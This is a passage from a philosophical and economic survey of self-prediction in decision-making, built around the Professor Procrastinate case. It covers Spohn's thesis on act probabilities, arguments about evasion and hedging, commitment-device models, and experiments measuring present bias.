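These agents choose as evidential decision theory recommends, picking the act that would be the best news if they learned they had performed it. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two identical copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy that expects its twin to do whatever it does values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because it treats the twin's act as fixed, and defecting yields more whichever act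 that is.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents give some initial probability to the true universe, their behaviour converges to an approximate equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each agent does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' acts correlate with its own.

The theory shows that a mathematically coherent agent can have probabilities for its present acts. The agent still compares its acts by what it expects given each of them, and the probability of each act cancels out, so the theory doesn't refute Spohn's point about evaluation. The agent's probabilities for its acts matter because they affect what it learns. Liu and Price can accept such agents, since they grant that some systems predict their own present acts. They would ask whether the part of a system that makes the prediction also takes responsibility for the choice.

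### Which acts the thesis covers

Most defenders of the strong thesis apply it only to the choice an agent is making now. Levi says that an agent can predict her choices at other times in the same way she predicts other people's choices. White makes a similar distinction with the examples of getting out of bed and telephoning one's mother.

Spohn's 1977 rule refers simply to "acts", so it is less obvious how far it extends. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, considers two interpretations and prefers the one that covers acts the agent can perform now, even if they extend into the future. The other covers acts she can't perform yet. Rabinowicz reports that in 1978 Spohn seemed willing to apply the rule to future acts as well, but by 1999 Spohn allowed probabilities for them.

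Spohn interprets statements about one's later acts as statements about later decision situations. When Procrastinate says on Monday that she probably won't write the review next week, she is predicting her later state of mind, much as she might predict another person's. She isn't assigning a probability to any of the options she has on Monday.

The line between present and later choices is not always clear. Rabinowicz mentions the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell whether he is facing a choice for the first time or has already faced an identical one. To decide what to do, he may need to estimate how he will choose if he faces it again. But he knows he reasons the same way each time, so the estimate applies equally to the choice he is making now.

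Procrastinate can always tell Monday from the following week, but she will write the review only if she agrees. Her overall probability for writing is therefore her probability for agreeing times q, the probability that she will write given that she agrees. According to the strong thesis, she has no probability for agreeing while she is deciding on Monday, so she has no overall probability for writing either. But the thesis doesn't exclude conditional probabilities such as q. Even if Spohn and Levi are right about act credences, she can still value agreeing at 10q and decline.

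## Whether planning around your own faults evades responsibility

Even if Procrastinate can rationally use q on Monday, she may be acting irresponsibly. Some philosophers think that a person who plans around her own failings treats her future choices as things that merely happen to her. White imagines a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only predicting what he will do. White regards this as bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for refusing to take responsibility for oneself. Hieronymi counts Procrastinate's case among the "unhappy cases" that raise the same suspicion. Yet we also expect people who know their faults to take precautions.

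### Two cases and one calculation

Suppose it is Mother's Day and you expect to say something cruel if you call your mother. A kind call would be best, but you could send an email instead, which would be a little cold but wouldn't hurt her. White thinks it is arguably right not to call. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, also find this choice acceptable.

Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret and trusts him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out eventually, so he decides he may as well tell it today to a popular crowd who would like him better for it. White thinks this is wrong, and so do Schwenkler and Bierson. They all think it would still be wrong if Pierre told the secret to cheer someone up.

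A plain expected-value rule can approve both choices. Suppose the figures are these:

| | Best course | Second best | Worst | Chance of the best course if you attempt it | Value of attempting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's Day | Kind call: 10 | Email: 4 | Cruel call: −10 | 0.2 | −6 |
| Pierre | Keep the secret for good: 10 | Tell it now and benefit: 1 | Tell it later for nothing: 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

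Emailing has a higher expected value than phoning (4 versus −6), and telling the secret now has a higher expected value than keeping quiet (1 versus 0.5). If only the email is justified, something other than expected value must distinguish the two cases.

### Marušić: predicting instead of deciding

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić describes a fault he calls "epistemic evasion". When it is up to you whether to do something, you evade the decision if you settle whether you will do it by looking at evidence of what would happen if you decided to, rather than at the reasons for and against doing it. You then treat a practical question about what to do as a theoretical question about what will happen. For example, how you speak to your mother is up to you, so if you predict from past phone calls that you will be cruel to her, Marušić would say that you are treating your own words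 as outside your control.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, describe the problem as how to consider evidence in making a decision without turning the decision into a prediction. As Schwenkler and Bierson explain, Marušić allows two uses of evidence. Someone who is thinking of giving up coffee may count the effort and the disruption to her work, because these are drawbacks of quitting, not her chances of failing to quit. And a gambler who has decided to stop may stay out of casinos because he would probably give in there, since he is using that evidence to carry out a decision he has already made.

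Schwenkler and Bierson argue that Marušić still gives the wrong answer on Mother's Day. For Marušić, an act is entirely up to you if you can fail only by ceasing to try. If you expect to start the call to your mother politely and then stop trying, staying polite is still entirely up to you, so on his view the prediction that you will stop doesn't justify refusing to call. Marušić could answer that sending an email instead is like staying out of the casino, because it carries out a decision not to hurt your mother. But then the same email would be responsible if you began by deciding not to hurt her and evasive if you began by asking whether to make a kind call.

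White replies more directly that when you predict you will be cruel, you treat your later words as something you can't settle *now*, because you expect to abandon any resolution once you are on the phone. You can still accept that you will choose those words and be responsible for them. White agrees that it is a failing if your conclusions about how to behave don't determine how you will behave. But you have to face this failing, and you can't if you disregard the evidence for it.

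Marušić also argues that self-prediction distorts how people weigh their reasons. It seems irrational to intend to do something while believing that you probably won't. So someone who relies on predictions will think her reasons justify a decision only if they make it likely that she will follow through. But if she is bad at considering her mother's feelings, that doesn't make those feelings matter less.

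White accepts the point about intention for the sake of argument but replies that, as in Green's case, the reasons for the whole course still bear on the first step. In the table, a kind call is worth 10 however unlikely it is. Marušić's complaint is much stronger against someone who drops the kind call from her options, because she then gives the reasons for it no weight. White agrees that dropping it would be evasive.

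### Enoch: "I'm not going to"

In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) follows the political philosopher David Estlund in arguing that a theory of justice isn't mistaken just because people are unlikely to live up to it. Enoch supports this with an example about one person. If someone tells you that you ought to save a drowning child, "I can't" may refute the claim, but "I'm not gonna" is barely intelligible as a reply and doesn't protect you from blame.

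In Enoch's version, a journal asks Professor Procrastinate to referee a paper. Enoch thinks he ought to accept and send his report on time, but given that he won't, he should at least decline. Enoch then supposes that an assistant answers the journal's requests. The assistant simply ought to decline, because one person's likely failure can change what another ought to do.

To answer Enoch's objection about the drowning child, White separates two claims:

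- What you have most reason to do doesn't depend on what you would or would not be willing to do.
- What you have most reason to do now doesn't depend on what you are willing to do *now*.

White finds the second claim plausible because reasons couldn't guide your decision if they changed with whatever you were inclined to decide. This explains why the bystander has no excuse, since he is only reporting his present unwillingness when he says "I'm not going to." But the person who sends an email relies on what she would be unwilling to do later, during the call. Only the first claim rules that out, and White thinks that insisting on it may just assume that self-prediction is illegitimate.

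The second claim still limits which predictions you can use. If you expect to be cruel because you already intend to be, you can't cite the prediction as a reason not to call, and should give up the intention instead. Procrastinate can use her prediction on Monday if she sincerely means to write the review but expects to put it off anyway. She is then in much the same position as Enoch's assistant, because she has to answer the request before someone else, her later self, decides whether to do the work.

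### White's limit on self-prediction

White still thinks there is some truth in the charge of evasion, because it fits Pierre. His second-best course doesn't avoid what is mainly wrong with the worst one. Telling a friend's secret for nothing is bad mainly because it betrays her, and Pierre still betrays her if he tells it now for some benefit. By contrast, emailing your mother instead of making a cruel call avoids hurting her, which is the main reason the call would be bad. Pierre's selfishness isn't the problem, since his choice would be no better if he wanted to cheer someone up.

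White turns this difference into a rule. Let A be the best course, B the second best and C the worst. The rule excludes any reason for preferring B to C that also favours B over A. White calls such reasons "ideally defeated", because the reasons for A would outweigh them if you could rely on yourself. Under this rule, you may choose B only if the remaining reasons are enough to justify it, given the risk of ending up with C.

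Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call but not to a kind one, so it stays on the list. If an email would also save you half an hour, you have to cross that reason out, because the email would save just as much time compared with a kind call. Pierre has to cross out his popularity, which lowers the value of telling the secret now from 1 to 0 in the table, so keeping quiet has the highest value, 0.5. But if Pierre expected to blurt out the secret later, when it would do his friend far more harm, he could tell it now to spare her that greater harm, because that aim doesn't conflict with keeping the secret for good.

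Under what White calls an "anti-opportunism constraint", you may use a prediction to limit the damage from a fault, but not to collect benefits you would have to give up without the fault. The constraint also rules out the reasoning of Gabi, who bought a tablet today because she would otherwise have bought it tomorrow instead of saving three lives. The three people die either way, and she only gets the tablet a day sooner. Procrastinate may decline the review so that the student doesn't end up with no offer, but she may not count her own relief at having no review to write as a reason for declining.

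The constraint works only if different kinds of value can conflict. White concedes that it would exclude nothing if the only value were, say, total happiness. It also works only if the best course stays under consideration. If Pierre dropped "keep the secret for good" because he predicted that he wouldn't do it, he would be left with telling it now or telling it later. Without the best course to compare these with, he couldn't exclude the reason for telling it now. White's account therefore gives a person a reason not to drop an option just because she expects not to take it.

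### Acts that support your agency

Patty is trying to give up smoking and has an almost full pack of cigarettes. She knows that she may well relapse, so she keeps the pack to save about $10 if she does. White thinks something is wrong with her reasoning, but her reasoning doesn't violate the anti-opportunism constraint, because saving money is compatible with giving up smoking for good.

White calls throwing the pack away an "agency-supporting act" because it removes an obstacle to what Patty has resolved to do. Other examples are setting up incentives, learning to direct one's attention and asking friends for support. These acts often have a downside that the person will face only if she fails, such as having to buy another pack. White considers a further rule that Patty should ignore or discount such downsides. Under this rule, she could still put an expensive ashtray in storage instead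 of throwing it away, since keeping it there wouldn't make her more likely to smoke.

Patty may not need a further rule. If giving up were worth $5,000 to her, raising her chance of success by 0.2 percentage points would cover the cost of throwing away a $10 pack. White is unsure whether this fully explains what is wrong with keeping the pack, and leans towards thinking that people should prioritize finding the plan most likely to succeed over limiting their losses if they fail, partly because this expresses a commitment to acting well. Blocking out Thursday would be an agency-supporting act for Procrastinate, even though she would waste the day if she then didn't write.

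### Schwenkler and Bierson: results and rules

Schwenkler and Bierson agree with White about Pierre but explain the case differently. They use "hedging" to mean choosing a worse course because you might not follow through on the best one. Whether you may hedge depends on a distinction they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, between reasons and *logoi* (the plural of the Greek *logos*).

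A reason, in Anscombe's narrow sense, concerns a good or bad result, as in "you can't move that, because the shelf would fall down." Rules, rights and promises are *logoi*, as in "you can't castle, because it is against the rules of chess." Anyone can see what is bad about a fallen shelf, but if we try to say what is wrong with breaking a promise, we end up saying that it wrongs the other person, and that the wrong consists in breaking a promise to them. Similarly, a factory might pay $1,000 for dumping chemicals in a river whether the charge is a fine or a fee, but only a fine means that the factory did something it was not permitted to do.

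A *logos* also works differently from a reason in deliberation. We weigh reasons for and against our options, whereas a *logos* limits which options we may weigh. If a chess player has already moved her king, she may not castle, even if castling would save her queen. A reason to prevent the shelf from falling is also a reason to tie your shoelaces so that you don't trip into it, but a rule against a move is not in itself a rule against an earlier move that will lead you to break it.

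Self-predictions can affect reasons in two ways. Suppose a friend invites you to her wedding, and you expect that your fear of flying will keep you off the plane. Accepting is less likely to get you to the wedding, which Schwenkler and Bierson call "disconnection". It also creates an "increased cost", since your friend will reserve a place for you and you will pay for a flight. It is therefore permissible to decline. But suppose you have already promised to go, and then receive an equally attractive invitation for the same dates that doesn't require a flight. You can't justify accepting it on the grounds that you would probably have missed the wedding anyway.

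Pierre makes the same mistake as someone who breaks that promise. He treats betrayal as a bad result he might as well get some good out of, but his duty to his friend rules out betraying her for that kind of reason.

These rules can have exceptions. Suppose you promise to attend a friend's anniversary party and then learn that it will be in a Las Vegas casino. If you have a gambling addiction and might lose your family's savings, you may break the promise. Schwenkler and Bierson explain that a serious enough danger can justify breaking a promise, whether or not it comes from your own weakness. You can therefore always take your weakness into account, but the harm it could cause may not justify breaking the rule.

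If Procrastinate is free to refuse the student, she may hedge by declining. If she has already agreed, she must not abandon the review for a more interesting project that she is more likely to finish. In Smith's original case, the student is in Procrastinate's department, so her job may already oblige her to help. If it does, Schwenkler and Bierson think she should agree and immediately arrange whatever will make her follow through. If nothing would, they think she must resign.

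On this account, a person does leave some acts out of consideration, but not because she predicts that she won't do them. Pierre expects to tell the secret for fun, but he has to exclude that act, and he still has the option of keeping the secret even though he predicts he won't.

### Three versions of the diet

In White's diet case, a doctor has told a man to follow a strict diet to lower his cholesterol. He has never kept to a diet for long, so he sees little point in refusing the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. Schwenkler and Bierson describe a dieter who eats a small snack with no nutritional value because she would otherwise be famished later and buy junk food from a vending machine. They then suppose she is keeping a religious fast and reasons the same way.

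| Version | White's constraint | Schwenkler and Bierson's distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza at lunch | Forbids it | Forbids it only if the diet is a rule |
| Small snack to avoid junk food | Allows it | Allows it |
| Small snack during a religious fast | Seems to allow it | Forbids it |

White's dieter can't count the pleasure of pizza as a reason, because it favours eating pizza over keeping to the diet. The snacker may count her wish to avoid eating something worse, since that wish gives her no reason to prefer snacking to eating nothing. The same is true during the fast, so White's constraint seems to allow the snack then too. Schwenkler and Bierson call this kind of reasoning perverse, because someone who is fasting has a rule against eating and not just a reason to limit calories.

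Schwenkler and Bierson's own account has trouble explaining why the man shouldn't eat the pizza. They agree with White that he is making a self-serving excuse, but if he is dieting only for his health, his reasons are all about results. If one lunch makes almost no difference and he will probably give up the diet anyway, those reasons favour eating the pizza. Schwenkler and Bierson can say that he is wrong about the odds, or that he should have given himself a rule. They think most people are better off with such rules, because weighing each cigarette or snack separately makes excuses easy. In another of their cases, a former smoker has resolved to quit but expects to lapse with an old friend who smokes terrible cigarettes. Because he has given himself a rule, he shouldn't buy a better brand to take along.

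Procrastinate's policy of refusing requests like the student's could also be a rule of this kind. She would then leave "agree" out of her options because of the rule, and her prediction would be one of her reasons for adopting it.

### Treating your own faults like other people's

Schwenkler and Bierson give two examples in which White's constraint seems to exclude too much. In the first, a billionaire will make a massive gift to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. Registering would mean missing your child's piano recital, and you probably wouldn't do the training. The recital is a reason to refuse even if you would finish, so White has to say that it doesn't support refusing. Unless failing would do some further harm, nothing else counts in favour of refusing, so you would have to register however small your chance of finishing.

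The second example changes Pierre's case. Leanne's friend tells her a funny but harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. Later she has a chance to improve her standing by telling it, which would be worth $5 to her. Suppose that if she keeps quiet then, she has a 10 per cent chance of winning the bet. Keeping quiet has an expected value of $2, so telling seems sensible. White's constraint forbids this, because the $5 also favours telling over keeping quiet all night. Schwenkler and Bierson allow it because only money is at stake and not a friend's trust.

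Schwenkler and Bierson also argue that we should take our own faults into account just as we do other people's. If a friend were hiring someone, you would warn her about a candidate who often breaks his promises. Suppose you are applying for a job as a firefighter, and the person who would otherwise get it is much braver than you. Schwenkler and Bierson think you must consider how likely you are to stop trying when you are in danger. Marušić's account seems to prevent this, because trying is up to you. By the same principle, Enoch's professor should give his record as much weight as his assistant would.

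To use this case against White, they add that you are also slightly less fit than the other candidate, though not enough to make taking the job wrong if you were brave. Public safety is now a reason to refuse the job even in the best case, so White's constraint seems to exclude all public safety considerations, including the danger from your cowardice. White could reply that the two dangers are separate, and that you have to exclude only the danger from your lack of fitness, because only that danger would exist even if you were brave. This reply seems to work for the firefighter, but it doesn't help with the marathon or Leanne's bet, because each involves a single benefit that can't be divided this way.

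Schwenkler and Bierson's account fits more of the cases, but they don't offer a full defence of Anscombe's distinction. They also leave open whether someone can fully commit herself to an act while having good evidence that she won't do it.

### Louise: rough odds

Louise (2009), in *I won't do it!*, argues that predictions of wrongdoing affect what a person objectively ought to do, and that the person can use them in her own deliberation under certain conditions. Louise (2007), in *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, applies the idea to how much people should sacrifice for strangers. You could commit to a life of great sacrifice, or to one in which you give a moderate amount and keep your own projects. The first would do far more good if you kept it up, but you almost certainly wouldn't.

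Louise thinks you should take a prediction like this into account when the evidence for it is very strong. But you can't work out exact odds for your own conduct while regarding yourself as the person who decides it, so you can only roughly discount the value of the more demanding life. Suppose the demanding life would do 100 units of good if you succeeded and none if you failed, while the moderate life would reliably do 20. If your chance of success is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the demanding life is worth between 10 and 40 units. You can't tell which commitment is better, so Louise concludes that you may choose either.

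This permission depends on not averaging the chances in that range. Someone who weighted them equally would get 0.25, value the demanding life at 25 and have to choose it. Louise accepts that an onlooker can often estimate the odds more precisely and so judge that one choice is required, but is unsure how serious a problem this is.

Another objection is that lazy and selfish people could excuse themselves from helping anyone. Louise replies that any agent can carry out a decision to give a minimal amount. Louise also suggests that you might appeal to a predicted failure only if normal people would have trouble following through too. But most people can finish one review, so Procrastinate would then have to ignore her record, and the student would bear the risk. This conflicts with Louise's view that the more is at stake, the less defensible it is to take risks. For example, Louise thinks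 it would be wrong to pledge your savings to a charity when you have extremely good reason to think you would break the pledge, if the charity would stop its appeal because of it and people would die if you backed out.

Louise's method lowers the value of an unlikely course but doesn't remove it from the options. A person who chooses the demanding life and keeps it up deserves praise for overcoming her record. She couldn't have chosen that life if her record had removed it from her options.

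### Baker: an inconsistent picture of agency

According to Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, nobody has found an answer that fits all our intuitions because the intuitions contradict one another. Baker's main example is a tennis player called Bob, who has just lost a match. He ought to shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that if he went up to the net he would punch him. He is free not to. After some revision, Baker finds four claims that ordinary morality seems to accept and that can't all be true:

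1. If a trait would lead you to do wrong in some situation, even freely, you have decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, as long as you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. If you have most moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it, unless you can't meet all your obligations.
3. An act that would otherwise be wrong doesn't become right because you would freely do something worse if you didn't do it.
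4. Bob can meet all his obligations.

The first claim implies that Bob has decisive reason to walk away, and the second and fourth imply that he is then justified in doing so. But walking away without shaking hands is rude, and the third claim implies that his temper can't make it right.

The third claim is harder to give up when the stakes rise. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever with a spider on it. She is free to hold on, but if she tried, her fear of spiders would make her let go and run, and everyone would die. If she instead sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half the workers will survive. Baker thinks she can't justify letting half of them die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

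Possibilists and actualists can therefore each show that the other view has absurd consequences, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Any consistent view conflicts with at least one of the four claims, so its defenders have to say which they reject and why.

Baker traces the contradiction to two ways of thinking about a bad temper. If it is part of Bob's circumstances, he should manage it as he would a dangerous object, and we can blame him only for managing it badly. If it is part of his free will, he is fully responsible for it but doesn't need to manage it, because he can simply choose not to punch anyone. Baker thinks we can't sensibly hold both views at once, because they have different implications for what Bob is responsible for.

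Baker's preferred remedy, adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson, is to identify a person with her capacity for reason and to treat self-control as an imperfect skill. Bob is "strictly" free to do something only if he would be sure to succeed if he tried, and "loosely" free if he would have a reasonable chance. Advice about what he has most reason to do depends on what he is strictly free to do, so he should walk away. Blame depends on what he is loosely free to do, because holding people responsible encourages them to improve their self-control.

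This could explain why possibilism seems less plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. We accept social pressure on people to control themselves for the sake of others, but would find the same pressure intolerable if it were only for their own good. However, the remedy has the drawback that it implies that whenever someone gives in to temptation, something outside her rational control has overpowered her, so vice and compulsion differ only in degree. Baker presents the remedy as attractive but unproven.

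If Procrastinate's self-control is imperfect in this way, "agree and review" is not one of her strict options on Monday, though she can still weigh q when she decides whether to agree. Baker objects to leaving out acts that people are free to do "simply because we will decide not to take them". On this remedy, Procrastinate instead leaves out "agree and review" because she lacks full control over writing the review. Her poor record is evidence that she lacks this control, but a prediction that she won't write the review is not enough by itself to justify leaving the option out.

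## How well people predict themselves, and what removing options achieves

When Procrastinate leaves finishing the review out of her options, she changes her reasoning on Monday but nothing about the following week. If she agrees, she will still be able to write the review or put it off, and her chance of writing it will still be q. She could instead arrange things so that she can't put it off. That would remove the bad act she expects to do, whereas her reasoning on Monday only leaves out the good act she expects not to do.

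Only the binding arrangement can make a better outcome reachable. Whatever she leaves out of her reasoning, she can still only agree or decline on Monday, and with q at 0.2 the most she can expect is 6. If she agreed and couldn't put the review off, she would get 10, and possibilists, actualists and securitists would all tell her to agree. A change in her thinking can also help if it makes her more likely to write, but then the gain comes from the higher q, not from the shorter list of options.

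A binding deadline often works less directly, by removing the alternative that tempts the person. Suppose Procrastinate puts reviews off because she always thinks she will write them next month. If she asks the hiring committee to refuse anything that arrives after Thursday, she can no longer leave the review until next month. On Thursday she must choose between writing it now and never writing it. She may well write it, though the deadline doesn't guarantee that she will.

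### What a menu is worth

Economists use the word "menu" for the set of options that a person leaves for her later self. On the standard theory, a menu is worth as much as the best item on it, so adding items never makes it worse. This theory can't explain the example in *Preference for Commitment* (Dean 2022) of a dieter who prefers a restaurant that serves only fish and salad to one that also serves burgers.

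Strotz's explanation is that the dieter's ranking will change by the time she orders. In *Temptation*, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) state the model with two utilities, u for how she ranks the items now and v for how tempting they will be later. A sophisticated agent expects her later self to pick the item with the highest v, so she values the menu by the u of that item. Once Procrastinate has agreed, her menu is "write" and "put off". If she is sophisticated and putting off has the higher v, she values this menu at 0 and a menu with only "write" at 10. A naive agent expects her later self to share her present ranking, so she values both menus at 10 and has no reason to prefer the shorter one.

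One common explanation for why rankings change is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists represent it by multiplying later costs and benefits by a number β (beta), which is 1 for someone without the bias. A chore might cost 7 units of effort today and bring 10 units of benefit tomorrow. A person whose β is 0.6 counts the benefit as only 6 today, so she puts the chore off. A week earlier, the cost and the benefit were both in the future, so she discounted them equally and wanted to do the chore. If she is sophisticated, she knows her β is 0.6. If she is partly naive and thinks it is 0.8, she expects to count the benefit as 8 and wrongly predicts she will do the chore.

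Strotz's agent is certain how her later self will choose, but Procrastinate has only a probability. The random Strotz model, which Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, takes from Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, allows for this. It values a menu x as follows:

V(x) = ∫ max{u(p) : p ∈ M_w(x)} μ(dw)

Here w is a ranking that her later self might have, and μ is her probability distribution over such rankings. M_w(x) contains the items on menu x that rank highest under w. If several items tie, she assumes that her later self will pick the one she now prefers. The integral averages the results over all the rankings she thinks possible.

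Procrastinate needs only two rankings. With probability q her later self will prefer to write, and with probability 1 − q she will prefer to put the review off:

- V(write, put off) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q
- V(write) = 10

Once she has agreed, a device that guarantees the review is therefore worth up to 10 − 10q to her, which is 8 when q is 0.2. If she can get the device before she answers the student, it is worth only 4, because without it she would decline and get 6.

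The device is worth less if circumstances might change. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a family emergency, in which case having to write the review would be worth −20 and putting it off would still be worth 0. With the device she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. Without it she expects 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so after agreeing to the review she should pay at most 5.2 for the device. Dean describes the preference for flexibility as a powerful force against the preference for commitment.

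### When resisting temptation has a cost

In Strotz's model, a person wants to remove an item only if she fears choosing it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which she may want to remove an item that she expects to resist:

W(x) = max[u(p) + v(p)] − max v(r)

Both p and r range over the items on the menu. She chooses the item with the highest sum of u and v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting item minus the v of the item she chooses.

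Let writing the review have a u of 10 and a v of 0, and let putting it off have a u of 0 and a v of 4. Procrastinate writes, because the sum for writing is 10 and the sum for putting it off is 4. But the menu is worth only 10 − 4 = 6, because she has to resist the temptation. She would give up as much as 4 in value to remove "put off", even though she is certain to write. If putting it off had a v of 5, agreeing would be worth 5 and she would do better to decline, even though q is 1. The threshold for q assumes that S already includes any burden of following through. If putting it off had a v above 10, she would put it off and the menu would be worth 0, as in Strotz's model.

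Wanting a commitment device therefore does not prove that someone expects to fail. Dean points out that the reverse inference is also unsafe. Someone who values the open menu at 6 may be certain to write at a self-control cost of 4, or she may be a random Strotz agent with a q of 0.6 who never resists temptation.

### Forecasts of one's own work

Researchers have tested self-prediction with dull tasks that are easy to count. In Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. They also predicted their later choices, and the estimates for individuals imply that they foresaw only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias.

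Fedyk (2024), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar task and also asked participants to make predictions about other people. The estimated β was 0.82, while participants' predictions implied a β of 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves, so they expected present bias in others but not in themselves. In a classroom survey in the paper's 2016 draft, students overestimated how early they would hand in an assignment, but were more accurate about their classmates.

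Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found more self-knowledge. They recruited 138 people online for a three-day study and analysed the 80 whose answers were complete and sufficiently consistent. Participants assigned 14 per cent more tasks to future days than to the present day, and predicted a difference of about 10 per cent. The two figures did not differ to a statistically significant degree. About three quarters correctly predicted the direction of their bias, including some who chose more work when it was immediate.

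| Study | Time between sessions | Estimated β | β that participants expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | One week | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | One week | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | One day | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to predict tomorrow's choice than next week's. Unlike the other two studies, theirs also estimated bias about effort separately from bias about money, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

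These studies asked people how much work they would do. In *Learning about One's Self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) asked for probabilities, which are closer to q. On two dates, 187 participants could complete up to 40 screens of a tedious task, such as counting zeroes in a table. About five days before each date, they gave probabilities for completing at least 20. At the start, they put the chance of reaching 20 on the second date at 61.4 per cent on average. After seeing how they did on the first date, they lowered it to 53.7 per cent. On the second date, 43.6 per cent reached 20.

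Participants might have named high figures to push themselves to work. To check, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann randomly varied whether the stated probabilities affected participants' pay, and found that linking the two did not increase effort. They also found that people revised their forecasts by about as much as Bayes' rule required, even when the second task was different from the first. The forecasts stayed too high because they had started too high. Still, they improved eight times as much as participants had anticipated, which suggests that people may undervalue the kind of trial that could tell Procrastinate her q.

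Le Yaouanq's earlier paper describes a way to measure q without asking Procrastinate for it. After she has agreed, she is offered a lottery that would replace her later choice and produce the review with probability κ (kappa). She should accept if κ is above q, so her q is the κ at which she is indifferent. Unlike a bet on her own conduct, the lottery gives her no new reason to write.

Le Yaouanq tried the method on memory. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website, or accept a fixed chance of the prize whether they remembered or not. Le Yaouanq compared the chance each person would accept with how often that person logged in, and classed 56 per cent as overconfident, 29 per cent as accurate and 15 per cent as too pessimistic. Forgetting differs from weakness of will, so these proportions may not hold for procrastinators. In cases of temptation,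 an accurate person could also look pessimistic, because she would accept a lower fixed chance of the prize to avoid the effort of self-control.

### Single answers and probabilities

Some apparent overconfidence may come from asking for a single answer. Someone who thinks 50 screens of work is her most likely choice may answer "50" while giving that outcome only a 40 per cent chance. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, asked for both single answers and probabilities in a pilot with 58 usable participants, who chose an amount of work for the following week and then chose again when the week came. When asked for a single answer, 86 per cent predicted that they would keep to their first choice, but only 59 per cent did. When asked for probabilities, only 24 per cent were certain what they would do, and the predicted rate of changes was close to the actual rate.

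The probabilities still contained serious mistakes. Half of the people who reduced their workload had given zero probability to the amount they ended up choosing. People also made the opposite mistake. Of the few who gave themselves no chance of keeping to their first choice, 38 per cent kept to it. This matters for restricting options, because someone who is sure she won't follow through may be wrong. These results are tentative because the sample was very small. Coutts and Toussaert planned to have 1,000 participants in the full study, and their registration listed no public data when they last updated it in September 2025.

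Fedyk's results suggest that Procrastinate might get a better forecast by asking someone else, but Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Crowds Believe in You* that other people's forecasts can also be too optimistic. They studied 6,150 markets on the website Manifold, where 1,660 people had asked questions such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" and others bet on the answer with the site's own currency. The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. This overestimate appeared within a day of trading, even where the person concerned never traded. Strangers on a website see a person's goal but may know little about her habits, so a colleague who remembers Procrastinate's last five reviews could make a more accurate forecast.

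### Who takes up commitment devices, and who gains

If people underestimate their failures, they will probably buy too little protection against them. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari in which 65 per cent of participants switched between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one depending on how far off both were. Casari offered these participants a way to commit to the larger payment of $110. When it was free, 61.5 per cent accepted, but when it cost $2, only 17.9 per cent did.

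People do use some commitment devices outside the laboratory. In a field experiment by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, a bank offered customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or amount they chose. More than 28 per cent accepted, though the account paid no extra interest, and savings rose significantly compared with a control group. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi reported that 78 per cent of employees offered a scheme that put part of each future pay rise into their pensions joined it, and 80 per cent of those who joined were still in it four pay rises later. The scheme changed what happened if employees did nothing, but they could still choose to save less by leaving.

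The evidence on study habits is also mixed. According to a summary in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026), a daily time limit that online learners imposed on themselves raised study time by 24 per cent and course completion by 40 per cent. In another trial, with 18,043 people, researchers invited learners to schedule their lectures in advance and found no improvement in persistence. In a third study, however, writing a concrete study plan raised completion by about 29 per cent. These results don't show that limits work better than plans, because the trials differed in more than how binding the device was.

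People do not always choose a device that would help them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that structured repayments benefit borrowers who turned them down. One explanation is that these borrowers were present-biased without knowing it. A survey measure of present bias did not support this explanation or predict who chose structured payments, but it used hypothetical questions and may have missed the bias. Still, Procrastinate shouldn't take her lack of interest in a device as evidence that she doesn't need one.

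Wanting a commitment device also doesn't show that someone has predicted her behaviour well. In Coutts and Toussaert's pilot, 36 per cent of participants paid a penny for each amount of work they removed from the next week's menu, and they often removed amounts they didn't expect to choose. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can explain this as a way to avoid the strain of resisting those options. Some of the demand may also be error, which Suchy and Toussaert (2024) planned to test with meal orders in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Mariana Carrera and others in which making people more aware of their bias could reduce their demand for commitment.

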